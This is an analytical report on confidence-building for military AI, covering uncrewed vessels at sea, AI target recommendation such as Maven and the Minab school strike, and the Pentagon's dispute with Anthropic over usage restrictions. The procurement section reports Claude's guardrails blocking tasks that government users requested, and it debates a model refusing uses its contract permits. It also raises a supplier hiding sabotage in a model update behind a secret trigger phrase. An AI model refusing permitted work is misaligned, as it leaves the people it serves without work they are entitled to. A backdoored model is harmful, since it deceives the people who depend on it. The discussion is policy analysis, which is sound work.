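A radio warning may work if a person is steering, but if software is steering, there may be nobody to answer, so silence is no sign of hostility. The turn could be a navigation error, a reckless operator's bluff or an attack that Country A ordered, so the captain may have to doubt the technology, the people and the state at once. Ukraine has sunk Russian warships with uncrewed boats full of explosives, so no captain can rule out an attack.

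Country A also has doubts, because a rival crew may approach an uncrewed craft just to see how it reacts, and the reaction can reveal the craft's programming or its operators' training. If the frigate sails too close, Country A may be unable to tell whether the crew is careless or gathering intelligence.

### Encounters so far

States have already seized, shot down and collided with each other's uncrewed craft, but few of the best-known encounters involved much autonomy.

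| Encounter | What happened | Who or what was steering |
|---|---|---|
| South China Sea, December 2016 | A Chinese navy crew took an American underwater glider and returned it five days later | Software following a set route, with new instructions from people when the glider surfaced |
| Near the Strait of Hormuz, June 2019 | Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk drone | A largely automatic flight system, with operators supervising from the ground |
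| Persian Gulf and Red Sea, August and September 2022 | Iranian crews seized three American Saildrones and later released them | Software sailing between points that people had chosen |
| Black Sea, March 2023 | A Russian fighter jet hit an American MQ-9 Reaper drone, which crashed | A remote crew |
| Poland, September 2025 | About 20 Russian drones crossed the border, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down | Mostly, it seems, automatic navigation to preset coordinates |

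No public evidence suggests that a dangerous decision by software caused any of these encounters. They show how states treat uncrewed craft, which is only part of the frigate captain's problem.

The glider was measuring water temperature and salinity, and an American ship was about to recover it. China said its sailors had picked up an unidentified object to protect passing ships. The Pentagon replied that the glider was plainly American property and that the Chinese crew had ignored radio calls. Iran also cited safety at sea when it seized the Saildrones. A government would find it much harder to explain the seizure of a crewed boat this way.

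Over the Black Sea, a Russian jet dumped fuel and flew in front of an American Reaper drone. Russia denied that the aircraft had touched, and the Pentagon published video from the drone's camera. In the CNAS report *Uncrewed but Confident*, Shugart (2024) points out that this conduct would have broken the 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement if the American aircraft had carried a crew. Shugart doubts that any confidence-building measure would have prevented the collision, since a state that wants to break such an agreement can do so. Extending the agreement to uncrewed aircraft might still have made the conduct easier to condemn.

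*How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (Dizikes, 2025) reports that Russia frequently flew drones into NATO territory in 2025. After the September incursion into Poland, Moscow said it had not planned to hit targets there, and Belarus said jamming had sent some drones off course. Poland's foreign minister accepted that one or two drones might stray, but not 19. He had no access to the drones' instructions, so he judged Russia's intent partly from the number of drones.

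### Losing a machine and losing a crew

Governments often react less strongly to the loss of an uncrewed vehicle than to the loss of a crewed one. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. After Iran destroyed the Global Hawk, which cost $130 million, President Trump stressed that nobody had been on board. The United States retaliated with a cyberattack instead of a military strike.

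Real incidents differ in too many ways to show that the absence of a crew explains the restraint. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, therefore ran the same fictional crisis seven times and changed only the aircraft (*Wargame of Drones*, 2022). A country called Katunia shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring US ally. Lin-Greenberg randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to teams of three to five. Each team played the planning staff of an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to recommend a response. Four teams learned that they had lost a Predator drone, and three that they had lost a plane and its crew of four.

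All three teams that had lost a crew recommended a military strike, but none of the drone teams did. One drone team concluded, "We are not going to war over a Predator." Two of the teams that had lost a crew also planned to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies, knowing this could worsen the crisis.

The drone teams worried that not responding to the loss would invite more attacks. One team proposed fighter escorts for future drone flights and threatened to use force next time. Lin-Greenberg expects that repeated attacks on drones could bring a stronger response, especially from a state with few drones.

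There were only seven games, but chance alone would rarely produce such a clean split. Suppose the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were always going to recommend strikes. There are 35 ways to choose three teams from seven, so the probability that those same three would be the ones to lose a crew is 1 in 35, or about 3 per cent. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who on average chose a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when its pilot survived.

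The choice of players and aircraft limits the findings more than the number of games does. The players represented the American military, and Chinese or Russian officers might react differently. They also faced no live opponent and no public anger. The lost drone was an old model worth about $4 million, and one player called it mostly disposable. The same players might care much more about losing a large uncrewed warship. Above all, the drone was remotely piloted, so the games cannot show how officers react to autonomous vehicles.

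A different experiment came closer to the frigate captain's problem. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence*, asked American national security experts about an accident in which a rival's weapon killed American troops. The experts thought retaliation was more warranted if the weapon used AI than if only humans operated it. Lin-Greenberg told Shulman, in *Of Arms and Algorithms*, that he guessed the experts were angry that the rival had left a life-or-death decision to a machine.

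So if the frigate sinks the uncrewed vessel, Country A may let the matter drop. But if the vessel rams the frigate and kills sailors, Country B may be angrier than if a human helmsman had made the same mistake. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments on the American public that varied the degree of autonomy. They asked about support for using force, trust in the systems, and blame for civilian deaths, so the results do not show how a government would respond to a foreign vessel.

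Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, argues that drone operations are less likely to escalate into wider conflicts than similar crewed operations. He also told MIT News that drones widen the range of situations in which leaders will use force. The total danger depends on both effects. With invented figures, 100 crewed encounters that each have a 1 per cent chance of escalating would produce one escalation on average. If drones halved the chance but tripled the number of encounters, the average would rise to 1.5. Lin-Greenberg also found in a wargame that rivals may be more willing to shoot down a drone because they expect little retaliation.

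### The 1972 agreement

During the 1960s, American and Soviet ships and aircraft often harassed each other at sea, and some ships collided. The two governments responded with the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the State Department published as *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas* (1972). They signed it in Moscow on 25 May 1972, and it took effect the same day.

Under the agreement, captains had to follow the existing international collision rules and stay well clear of the other side's ships. A ship shadowing another had to keep far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews could not simulate an attack by aiming guns or missile launchers at a passing ship, or shine searchlights at its bridge. Pilots had to approach ships with great caution and could not perform stunts over them. The two sides also agreed to give notice of dangerous activities, exchange information about collisions,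 and meet every year to review how the rules were working.

The agreement did not limit either fleet. Collisions and near-collisions became fewer and less severe afterwards, according to the 2024 CNAS report, though they did not stop. The general improvement in relations at the time may have contributed. In February 1988 two Soviet warships bumped two American ones in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed. The governments disagreed about whether the American ships had a right to be there, a dispute that rules about safe distances could not resolve.

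The United States and China signed comparable agreements in 1998 and 2014, but dangerous encounters have continued. Many take place in waters that China claims and the United States considers international, so each side can see the other as the intruder. Such agreements can help when both captains want to avoid an accident, but they do much less when a government has ordered its captain to risk one.

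### The proposed autonomous incidents agreement

In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled partly on the 1972 one. Scharre had led the Pentagon working group that drafted American policy on autonomy in weapons. Their proposal is an outline with no drafted clauses and mainly concerns craft at sea and in the air.

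This use case centres on a written set of rules for how autonomous craft should behave around other forces, which states could choose to make legally binding. The rules are meant to make the craft more predictable and to reduce doubt about how far a human intended the craft's actions. A foreign crew can see whether a vessel kept its distance, even though it cannot inspect the vessel's code. This is an advantage over the case of nuclear warning software, where a rival can observe almost nothing.

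Horowitz and Scharre want rules that states will follow out of self-interest. One example they give from the laws of war is the duty to accept surrender, since an army that kills prisoners encourages its enemies to fight to the end. They also draw on prize law, the old European rules on how ships could attack and seize others in wartime. Warships and privateers (private vessels licensed to raid enemy trade) operated largely on their own at sea, so rulers had to set limits in advance, much as programmers must now do for uncrewed vehicles.

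The agreement could also require states to share information about deployments in disputed areas. Officers from the two militaries would consult each other about unclear incidents, perhaps through a hotline. In the frigate example, the captain would need an answer from the hotline within four minutes, so advance information about the vessel would probably help more.

If states cannot agree on common rules, one country could announce its own. It might warn that its autonomous ships will fire back if anyone fires at them. If every country's ships fired only in response, and their sensors never detected fire by mistake, none would fire first. But suppose an armed vessel wrongly detects incoming fire once in 10,000 encounters, and a navy's vessels have 5,000 encounters a year. About once every two years, one of them would fire when nobody had fired at it.

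Horowitz and Scharre discuss two measures that could be part of the same agreement. One is to mark autonomous craft with paint, lights or radio signals that show how autonomous they are. The frigate's crew could check that a light was on, but not that it was accurate, and many craft switch between remote and autonomous control. The other is to keep autonomous craft out of certain areas, such as demilitarised zones or airspace near airline routes. Rivals could check compliance more easily, but a government may fear that staying out of disputed waters would weaken its claim to them.

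In 2020, Senior Colonel Zhou Bo of China's People's Liberation Army cited the 1972 agreement when he called for US–China confidence-building measures that would cover military AI. Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* argues that this is a good time for an autonomous incidents agreement, partly because the International Civil Aviation Organization is already working on model rules for uncrewed aircraft.

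The 2024 CNAS report develops the idea for the United States and China. It recommends extending existing rules to uncrewed craft, including the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which Pacific navies use. The United States would first make its own declaration alongside allies and partners, then seek small changes to its agreements with China. Later, the two countries could set aside radio frequencies for contacting uncrewed craft, promise not to blind each other's navigation sensors, and keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed craft.

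Either country could exempt its uncrewed craft from everything except the nuclear ban at any time. That option would make the agreement easier to sign but weaker in a crisis, although announcing an exemption would at least serve as a warning. According to the report, governments might set the rules aside in a serious crisis because attacking a drone gives them a step between protesting and killing people. If Lin-Greenberg is right, that step can be useful, and a rule that treated an attack on a drone like an attack on a crew would remove it.

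### From captains to software

The 1972 agreement relied on captains' judgement. An experienced officer knows roughly what "well clear" means in a storm or a crowded strait, but a programmer may have to replace the phrase with a number. Suppose Country A programs its vessel to turn away from any ship that comes within 1,000 metres. Once the frigate's captain discovers this, he can force the vessel out of the disputed area by repeatedly approaching to 900 metres. A human captain would notice the trick and might hold course. Country A could keep the distance secret or vary it, but then its vessel would be less predictable, which defeats the purpose of the agreement.

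Horowitz and Scharre note that people can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". They wrote in 2021 that even the most advanced AI could not understand such broad guidance. Leading AI models now can, although a small patrol vessel may not carry one. But a vessel that interprets its orders in light of the situation may be as hard for a foreign crew to predict as a human captain, and the crew would have less experience of how it behaves.

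Fixed rules do have advantages. Software does not get tired or try to impress its superiors, and human error is the most common cause of collisions at sea. If two navies agreed on a minimum distance for routine patrols, software might well keep to it more consistently than their captains do.

A greater danger is that the rules will not suit the machines. Before the First World War, prize law governed how warships could attack merchant ships. Submarines could comply only by surfacing, which exposed them to attack, so navies abandoned the rules and turned to unrestricted submarine warfare. Similarly, a navy may accept a rule requiring surface patrol vessels to broadcast their positions in peacetime, but it is unlikely to accept the same rule for underwater craft whose value lies in staying hidden.

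### Blaming the machine

According to the Future of Life Institute, Peter Asaro, who studies legal responsibility for autonomous systems, warns that states may blame a malfunction instead of taking responsibility for their decisions. A government cannot punish software as it could a reckless officer, which is also true in cyber operations. At sea, though, it can take other steps that a rival can see.

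If a software fault made one vessel ram the frigate, other vessels running the same software probably have it too. If Country A sincerely blames the software, it should withdraw those vessels or restrict their movements until engineers have fixed the fault, and Country B can see whether it does. A government that ordered the ramming would have to give up some of its patrols to support the lie. This test is weaker if Country A has only a few such vessels or blames a broken sensor on one of them.

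Country B may remain angry even if it believes the explanation, since the experts surveyed by Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg were less forgiving of AI accidents than of human ones. But that survey compared two kinds of accident, so it gives an innocent government no reason to let its rival think the ramming was deliberate.

It would be better to warn the frigate before a collision than to explain the accident afterwards. The 2024 CNAS report recommends a way for uncrewed craft to indicate that their operators have lost control. Ships already show two red lights, one above the other, to signal that they cannot manoeuvre as the collision rules require. An uncrewed vessel could switch these lights on automatically when its steering or control link failed, and the frigate's captain would know to keep away. A hostile government could also switch them on before a deliberate ramming. The two countries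 could make this deception harder by requiring the software to cut the engines whenever the lights come on, because the frigate's crew could then see whether the vessel was slowing down.

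## Use case: AI that recommends targets

When software recommends a target, the recommendation appears on a screen inside a headquarters, and people outside see only the strike. They have to take the armed force's word that an officer weighed the recommendation first. By contrast, a frigate's crew can watch whether an uncrewed vessel slows down.

### From data to strike order

One of the better-documented systems of this kind is the American Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes roughly four steps:

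1. Maven brings drone video, radar data, intercepted signals and documents together on one map. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.
2. Computer-vision models search the images for possible targets and draw a yellow box around each. Analysts can confirm or correct the labels.
3. An algorithm ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike a target, and the user compares their distance, fuel and time to strike.
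4. The user orders the strike and watches the result through the same system.

Anthropic's language model Claude has also run inside Maven. Such models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and find patterns across thousands of detections.

The system saves much labour. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time obtaining data and 3 per cent analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour or judgement. But these figures measure output, not how many of the targets were correct. Cutting staff may also remove people who would have noticed a mistake.

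Errors can enter at every step:

| Step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Data | An old record lists a school as a barracks, and the correction sits in another database |
| Detection | The model misses a camouflaged vehicle or mislabels a civilian one |
| Ranking | The list favours whatever the force can hit soonest |
| Approval | The officer accepts a bad recommendation, or dismisses a correct warning |
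| Assessment | Nobody reports the mistake to the people preparing the next strike |

Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Accuracy has probably improved since then, but the gap between good and bad conditions is the more useful finding, because an operator who learned to trust the yellow boxes on clear days could be badly misled on cloudy ones.

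### Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), Israel has used the Gospel and Lavender systems in Gaza to generate recommendations and search databases of suspected combatants. The Israeli military denied in 2024 that it used AI to identify militants, and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators spent only seconds on each target were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept.

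If commanders accept any recommendation with a 90 per cent chance of being right, operators who follow that rule will still approve about ten wrong targets in every hundred. Much of the doubt then moves from the operators to whoever set the threshold.

Ukraine uses the systems Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to combine sensor data and produce recommendations. Some Ukrainian drone developers are sceptical of letting software search for targets. One of them, Matviyuk, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

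American officials have been fairly open about using AI in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a video reported by DefenseScoop that AI tools sift data in seconds, but "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He did not name any systems. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that other senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The claim that Israel also uses Maven comes from five unnamed people cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

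The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and more than 13,000 by 9 April, according to Central Command figures in Vision of Humanity. A thousand a day is one every 86 seconds. This rate shows how much checking people had to do beforehand, but not how long an officer spent on each target, since many teams work at once and planners had weeks to prepare.

### The school in Minab

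On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. In a July letter, 25 US senators wrote that the strike reportedly killed at least 175 people, including about 120 children (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). Iranian state media reported that it killed 168 children and 14 adults.

American officials have conceded little on the record. Cooper said in May that the school was on an "active IRGC cruise missile base", meaning one run by Iran's Revolutionary Guards (Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026)). He later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relies on Bloomberg's reporting.

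Unnamed officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that the United States was responsible, and that the cause was probably ordinary human error, not new technology. According to later reports, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, but recorded this in a tool that wasn't connected to the official targeting database. Other staff reviewed the site several times afterwards, but nobody updated the record. The Decoder, summarising American newspapers, adds that the imagery was seven years old and that at least two intelligence databases have never fed data into the targeting database.

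The Pentagon's target-development platform did apparently display alerts that the intelligence was out of date, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Two sources told Cohen, for the CNN report *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency".

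If these accounts are right, people overruled a machine that was correct. Cooper's rule that humans make the final decision was in force and did not prevent the strike on the school. The accounts are anonymous, though, and officials who are expanding Maven have a reason to clear it of blame. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) noted in March that nobody had confirmed whether AI played any part in planning the strike. The later accounts explain why the record was wrong, but do not establish whether Maven recommended the site or moved it up a list.

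### Operators who trust too little or too much

The Minab accounts complicate the usual worry about automation bias. Operators can also reject good advice, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and that the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgement.

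*Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) found that few American military research programmes directly studied how much soldiers trust machines. Most tried to build trust into the machine, for instance by making its workings easier to explain.

By 2024, Horowitz and Kahn had run an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants tried to identify a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. This design can show when people switch from a correct answer to a wrong one, and when they keep a wrong answer despite good advice. Participants who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most.

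In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The researchers thought soldiers might do worse than civilians for reasons such as pressure to decide fast, or better for reasons such as training with AI. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 finished. The researchers compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier public sample. The cadets were less prone to bias and trusted the algorithm more appropriately.

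This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how officers would act in a wartime headquarters. The cadets were volunteers who earned a tiny course bonus for a survey that took a median of 12 minutes. None had yet served as an officer, and no one would die if they were wrong. The public sample also answered earlier, so a general growth in familiarity with AI may explain some of the difference. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove the training caused it.

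Civilian research is also mixed. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) identified nine studies that found evidence of automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks similar to their usual work, the bias was much weaker or absent. Targeting officers are experts with a strong reason to care, so laboratory results may exaggerate the problem. They also work under time pressure that few of these studies would reproduce.

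In older research that Kahn and colleagues cite, people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Operators who almost never see mistakes stop looking for them, so each improvement in Maven's detection could make operators less likely to catch its remaining errors.

### What a commander can tell from approvals

As with the border alerts, a commander cannot tell from the number of rejections whether operators are using their judgement. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and four teams review the same list.

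| Team (all figures invented) | Override rate | Wrong targets approved | Good targets rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 100 | 0 |
| Rejects 100 at random | 10% | 90 | 90 |
| Rejects 100 after checking | 10% | 20 | 20 |
| Distrusts the software and rejects half | 50% | 0 | 400 |

The second and third teams have the same override rate, but one approves more than four times as many wrong targets as the other. The fourth team approves no wrong targets but rejects nearly half of the good recommendations, and its commander might well blame the software.

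To tell these teams apart, the commander has to know which recommendations were wrong. After a real strike, this may not become clear for months, if ever. In an exercise, trainers can plant recommendations they know to be right or wrong, including a few to strike former military sites that are now civilian. They can count how many wrong recommendations each team catches and how many correct ones it rejects. Operators tend to be more careful when they expect a test, so the planted recommendations should be mixed in with ordinary ones and arrive at the usual pace.

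### Doubts from outside

Civilians in the areas being bombed cannot check any of this, and human rights groups are pressing for answers on their behalf. Human Rights Watch (2026) wants Congress to hold a hearing on how the military distinguishes civilians from combatants, including what role AI plays. Amnesty International UK wants investigators to establish how AI may have contributed to the intelligence, the targeting decision and the precautions at Minab, and to publish the results. Both organisations ask about people and procedures at least as much as about software. In September, a report by UN-backed experts cited the school strike as a possible American war crime and also accused the Iranian government of crimes against humanity (AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*).

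NATO members also use Maven, and an ally whose aircraft strikes a target from a shared list may be held responsible for the result. Its officers would need to know how old the imagery is and whether anybody dismissed a warning. Konaev and colleagues caution that joint operations could suffer if some allied commanders are more reluctant than others to use AI. But an ally that holds back because it cannot see the date of an image is being sensible, and training its officers to trust AI would be the wrong response.

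An adversary has the least reason to believe that approval is real. As with the camera mast at the border, a mistake looks like a deliberate attack to an outsider. Cooper's assurance would be literally true even if an officer had approved each target at a glance. President Trump made American explanations harder to believe when he suggested, without evidence, that images of missile fragments at the school might be AI-generated. He also doubted that anyone would ever be able to say what happened.

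### Who answers for a wrong target

In a live poll during Davidovic's session on human involvement at UNIDIR's Geneva conference, the audience spread responsibility in the targeting scenario over more than one actor. Afina and Mannsperger do not report how the votes split, and a conference poll is weak evidence about law or public opinion. The scenario is more useful for working out what to investigate. Afina and Mannsperger would have investigators examine the design, the testing, the limits in the operational specification, what the developer told the buyer, and the decision to deploy.

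Minab shows why that helps. An inquiry confined to the officer who approved the strike would miss the analyst's note that went no further, the reviewers who left the record unchanged and the people who never connected the databases. The last group is easy to forget. In *Integrators at War*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) call the people who fit an AI system into an existing organisation "integrators", and argue that failures are commonly blamed on either "design faults" or "user error" instead. They are writing about decisions to go to war, but their description also fits Minab well, because a correction there never reached the targeting database.

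One objection is that responsibility shared among a dozen offices may end up with none of them. Afina and Mannsperger reply that spreading accountability describes such systems more accurately and is not a way to evade responsibility. That is true of their analysis, but institutions can still use it for evasion. To guard against this, an armed force could name one official who answers for the age of the data, another for the testing and another for the approval rules before it deploys a system. The state remains legally responsible in any case.

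### Evidence that would justify reliance

Armed forces call their technical checks testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Verification means checking that software meets its specification, and validation means checking that it suits the job. A targeting system could pass verification but fail validation, for example if it detects buildings perfectly but its records wrongly describe one as a naval base.

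Realistic tests would therefore cover the whole chain, with old records, camouflage, bad weather and tired operators. Many tests are also needed, because a team that handles 300 independent test sites without a mistake could still have a true error rate as high as 1 per cent. (When there are no mistakes, a rule of thumb puts the upper limit, with 95 per cent confidence, at three divided by the number of tests.) Over 13,000 targets, 1 per cent would mean 130 mistakes. To lower the limit to 0.1 per cent, the team would need to handle about 3,000 sites without a mistake.

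Tests provide little evidence of how people behave once the war starts, so users also need logs. A useful log records what the officer saw, the date of each image, any warning, how long the officer took to decide, and why. If commanders dismissed warnings about Minab, such a log would show who did so and when. Logs would also help users interpret override rates when combined with results from planted cases.

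Legal review is the check most likely to go out of date. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the Protocol to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. The United States has not joined, but it reviews weapons under its own rules. It is debatable whether software that only recommends targets counts as a means or method of warfare. Müller and colleagues think the same rules arguably apply to AI that advises on going to war, but add that nobody can fully determine in advance how such systems will function.

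A missile changes little after approval, but Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the school strike, according to The Yeshiva World. Lawyers therefore have good reason to repeat their review whenever a new model, data source or type of target changes what the system does. Replacing Claude, which Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using after a contract dispute, would be one such change, because another model may summarise the same evidence differently.

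The last kind of evidence is an honest investigation of harm. American forces normally assess a strike in three stages, and in the third, analysts review all the relevant intelligence. Cohen reported that the first two stages were complete within a week of the Minab strike, but that nobody had ordered the third by early July. One American official said a separate independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, but another source said both could have gone ahead together. Central Command also let only a handful of officers see what investigators had found in interviews, so commanders who were still planning strikes could not learn from it.

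Some lessons led to changes in Maven that help it flag inconsistent intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Planners also now update target information more thoroughly before a strike. But Maven still cannot correct the official database, and more warnings will not help much if commanders can dismiss them as easily as before. A firmer rule would delay a strike on any target with an expired record until an analyst had looked at a recent image.

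### What outsiders could see

Governments could show more of this evidence than they do, though not all of it.

| Evidence | What a government could show | What it would probably keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Methods, number of trials, broad error rates | The conditions in which the system fails |
| Decision logs | The share of targets with a recent image | Target lists and intelligence sources |
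| Override rates | Results from exercises with planted errors | Live figures during a war |
| Legal reviews | Dates, legal standard, what triggers a new review | Details of tactics and weapons |
| Harm investigations | Causes, corrections, compensation | Names and intelligence methods |

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy who learns that detection fails in fog will move in fog. Commercial confidentiality also limits scrutiny, and Afina and Mannsperger describe contract terms that prevent independent researchers from finding out how systems work. Allies or a parliamentary committee with security clearance could inspect a random sample of logs, which would be better than a sample the armed force chose. An adversary would still have only the published summary.

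A government gains little by inventing its own mistakes, so a published investigation that finds fault with its own forces should persuade outsiders more than a good test score. The 25 senators asked for an unclassified version of the Minab report by 20 July, but the Pentagon had not released one by late September. Military secrecy may not fully explain this, since Cohen's sources said that the Pentagon and Central Command had begun to classify even basic planning details that the armed services used to share with each other.

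## Use case: buying military AI from companies and other states

An armed force that buys AI depends on engineers it does not command. The Pentagon, for example, depended on Palantir and Anthropic for its Maven targeting system. The engineers also depend on the armed force to use the AI only in the ways both sides agreed on.

### From contract to retirement

Suppose a defence ministry buys a general-purpose language model to summarise intelligence reports. At each stage, the buyer and the developer can see only part of the relevant information.

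| Stage | What the buyer cannot easily check | What the developer cannot easily check |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | What data the model learned from, and what its training taught it to refuse | What the armed force plans to do with it |
| Testing | Whether the developer left bad results out of its report | How the model performs in the buyer's secret tests |
| Use | Whether the developer or a subcontractor still has access | What users ask the model to do |
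| Update | What has changed besides the advertised improvements | Whether the buyer's other software still works safely with the new version |
| Retirement | Whether the developer has deleted the buyer's data | Whether the buyer has kept a copy of the model |

If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to read the ministry's prompts and change the model quickly. Running the model on the ministry's closed network protects the ministry, because the developer cannot see how the ministry uses it and the model stays the same until the ministry installs a new one. But the developer then has only a contract to limit that use.

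Updates are the hardest stage to check. Suppose a new version behaves badly on one prompt in 100,000. A ministry that runs 10,000 random tests has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing the fault, and would need about 300,000 for a 95 per cent chance. A saboteur could probably avoid detection even then by tying the bad behaviour to a secret phrase.

### What the Pentagon and Anthropic wanted

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes their relationship with the company as good at first. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis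 of foreign intelligence but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Defense secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording for all the department's AI contracts in January 2026. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law did not foresee. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) mentions that the Pentagon can already collect social media posts and concealed-carry permits. AI could make such records far more revealing.

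The Pentagon held that the law and elected leaders should decide what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier should have no veto. It also feared that the software might fail while troops were relying on it. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether the operation had used Claude. Anthropic called the question routine. But Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, said on a podcast that the question made him wonder what would happen if "some guardrail picked up" during the next raid (Fortune, 2026). Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use.

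Michael also said that, at a December meeting, Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its restrictions if officials called in real time. The company may have meant this as flexibility, but to an officer in the middle of an operation it would sound like having to ask a supplier for permission.

As in the border case, imagining software that never makes a mistake helps to sort these doubts. If Claude were flawless, Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons would largely disappear, because it was about reliability. Its objection to surveillance would remain, and so would the Pentagon's fear of a refusal, since a flawless model might still refuse as its developer intended. Most of the distrust was therefore about people, and better test results would not have removed it.

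### The blacklisting and the two rulings

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened otherwise to label the company a supply chain risk, and possibly to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the label the same day and told military contractors to end all business with the company.

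Within hours, OpenAI signed a contract that accepted "all lawful purposes" but kept the company's own safety guardrails. This settled the argument about terms but may not have resolved Michael's original worry, because a guardrail can cause a refusal even when the contract permits the use.

The Pentagon had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside one designation. The court found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the law used for the designation targets covert sabotage by an adversary, not open disagreement over a contract. It also pointed to an email that Michael sent Anthropic the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, which said the two sides were "very close".

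The government's explanation changed during the case. In mid-March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it could not reach a deployed model or see the Pentagon's prompts, and the government did not rebut this evidence. The government then argued that the company might poison a future version.

A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one under a broader 2018 law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that this law requires no bad motive. Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the Pentagon cannot keep using an old one forever. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation.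 *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the court noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had several times blocked tasks requested by government users. Judge Henderson dissented. She thought the law did not cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly, and warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

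The majority is right that updates give a developer continuing influence, and tests cannot rule out a hidden fault. But this is true of every supplier of opaque models, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than the others. The danger is a good reason to test updates and keep a second supplier, but a weaker reason to single out one company. Nobody disputes that the Pentagon may choose a supplier that accepts its terms, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The courts were deciding how much further than switching suppliers the Pentagon could go.

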